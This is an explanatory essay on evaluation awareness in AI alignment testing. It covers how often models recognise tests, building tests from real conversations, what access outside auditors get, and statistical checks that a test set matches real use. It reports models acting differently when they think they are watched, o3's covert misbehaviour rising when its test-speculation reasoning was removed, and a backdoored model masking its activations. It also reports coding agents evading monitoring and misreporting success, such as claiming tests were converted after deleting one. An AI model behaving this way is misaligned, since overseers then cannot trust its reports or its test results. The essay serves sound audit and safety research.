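Developers use alignment tests to argue that their models are safe to release, so whether models recognise the tests directly affects those arguments. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic cites its alignment assessment to support its claim that its models have no dangerous, coherent goals of their own. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic separately claims that the model could not undermine the assessment, and it discusses evaluation awareness and realism under that claim. METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the assessment was. It saw a risk that evaluation awareness had weakened the results, and knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

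Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document Anthropic published with the model. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice it made. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

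As cheema points out, these scores don't show whether recognition made the model's choices safer or more dangerous, or by how much. An auditor needs to know both the direction and the size of the effect to adjust a test result. The figures also depend heavily on the method. For Mythos Preview, Apollo Research quotes rates of 6.5% for unspoken awareness and 0.8% for stated awareness, while *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that model's system card, gives about 29% for transcripts from the main behavioural tests. A rising trend is meaningful only if the method and the set of tests stay the same.

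### Tests built from real conversations

A developer can make tests more realistic by starting from its own logs. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes removing identifying details from real conversations and having different models continue them from the same point. When OpenAI first described this approach, it wrote that evaluations drawn from production traffic avoided the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested. The December account is more cautious, mainly because of agents.

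In a chat, the new model only has to write the next reply, and everything before it is real. An agent may instead open a file or run a command that the original agent never tried, so the logs contain no result for it. OpenAI has another language model invent the result from a snapshot of the code and the recorded tool calls. Inconsistencies in these results can reveal that the environment is artificial. Suppose that each invented result has a 1% chance of containing a noticeable mistake. Over 100 tool calls, the chance of at least one is

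1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Long agent runs, where auditors most need realistic tests, are therefore the hardest to simulate.

Adding realistic details may not help if the task itself is odd. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* studied open models in scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave, and found that the models' awareness of being evaluated depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario was. Removing instructions to reflect on their own thinking eliminated this awareness, even in capable models. An auditor might do better to change the task than to add convincing names and emails.

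Even a test that a model believes is real may not match how the model is used. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a model that designs a company's security infrastructure in a test and believes the job is real. If the developer deploys it in a different cybersecurity role, its behaviour in the test may be a poor guide. Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic found that Claude models had reached real systems on the internet during some of its cyber evaluations, in one case while the model described its surroundings as a simulation. Behaviour that depends on a model believing it is being tested can therefore appear outside tests.

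### What outside auditors can see

Most of these checks require things only the developer has. Black-box access lets an auditor send prompts and read replies, while white-box access includes internals such as activations. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argued for white-box audits in general, and the company's 2026 article makes a more specific argument based on evaluation awareness.

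Its best evidence is an experiment with OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed the reasoning in which the model speculated about a test, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An outside auditor could not have done this through an ordinary interface, because it requires editing the model's reasoning in the middle of a run. Apollo Research asks developers to give outside evaluators:

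- the model's unedited reasoning, and its activations
- the ability to train the model further
- versions with weaker safety training
- a way to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested, if the developer's own staff have one.

More generally, it proposes that outside evaluators get whatever access the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators don't need it.

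Apollo performs such evaluations, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the o3 result supports its argument for editing reasoning. Its argument for access to activations is somewhat weaker. Apollo says that training can suppress a signal in the outputs more easily than one in the activations. That may be true on average, but one of the models with hidden triggers described earlier had learned to make its activations look normal, and a standard detector did poorly on it. Access to activations doesn't provide realistic inputs either. Apollo's list contains no sample of user traffic, though its rule about equal access might cover one. Without such a sample, an auditor could examine the model's internals in detail, but only on test inputs.

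Developers have reasons to refuse to give evaluators access. Activations and training details could help a competitor copy a model, user conversations are private, and every new person with access is a security risk. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also need to keep their test sets secret from the developer. A developer that sees the test prompts could train on them, deliberately or not, and the next model might then recognize them.

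People have proposed several ways to share access without disclosing everything. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine remote evaluation and the safeguards that would protect both sides. Apollo Research suggests that an independent third party review the sensitive material and publish only its conclusion. The reviewer could also build expertise across several developers, but only if such reviews became normal practice.

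OpenAI tried embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside the company, from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each sent one researcher. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers on site and gave them company devices that never left the building. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. Companies still worry that embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals.

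This access is deep, but an interpretability audit requires different material. Code and documents can show how a monitor works, but an auditor still needs conversations and activations to measure how often it fails. Document reviews have the same limitation. For its review of another part of Anthropic's risk report, METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. As a compromise, the auditor could write the test and the developer could run it on real traffic, returning only the error rates. No conversation would leave the company, though the auditor would need some way to confirm that the developer had sampled the traffic fairly.

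Outsiders can find some real traffic themselves. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, taken from a public dataset and from the traffic of Transluce, the research organisation where Zhang works. About 2% of the sessions, or roughly 170, contained severe cases of an agent evading monitoring, and about the same number contained severe cases of an agent misrepresenting its success. In one session, the agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it could not convert. An auditor could run the transcripts through an open model and record its activations, but that model would be processing another model's actions instead of taking its own. The people who share their sessions may also differ from other users.

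### How to show that a test set matches use

The most direct evidence would come from comparing the finding itself in both settings, much as Hsu and Arnesen compared behaviour. The auditor would compare a probe's two error rates, or the size of an intervention's effect, on test cases and on matched real ones. It isn't enough for a test to rank models correctly. In OpenAI's study, models that did better in the test also tended to do better in use, but every model's test score was too low. A developer could use such a test to choose between two models, but not to estimate how often either would ignore a warning.

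These comparisons need a fair amount of data. If a behaviour occurs in about 2% of sessions in both settings, and the auditor has *n* sessions from each, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / *n*).

It takes about 1,500 sessions from each setting to reduce this to one percentage point, which is still half of the rate itself.

An auditor could also check whether the model under audit, or a classifier trained on its activations, can tell the test cases from real ones. An AUROC near 50% would be encouraging but not conclusive, since a better classifier might succeed. A high AUROC would not necessarily invalidate the finding, because the two sets could differ in ways that don't affect it. To check whether recognizing the test affects the finding, the auditor can vary what the model is told about the test's purpose across three groups of runs. One group would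 be given the true purpose, another a false one and the third none, with text of equal length in each. If the probe's error rates or the effect of the intervention stay the same in all three, recognition probably doesn't explain the finding.

These methods don't work directly for harms that have never occurred in use, because there are no real cases to compare with the test. For such harms, auditors can check only that the harmless parts of the test resemble ordinary work, and that the finding holds for similar but milder misbehaviour, such as the false reports of success in Zhang's sessions. Auditors would also have to repeat the comparison for each new model. OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial.
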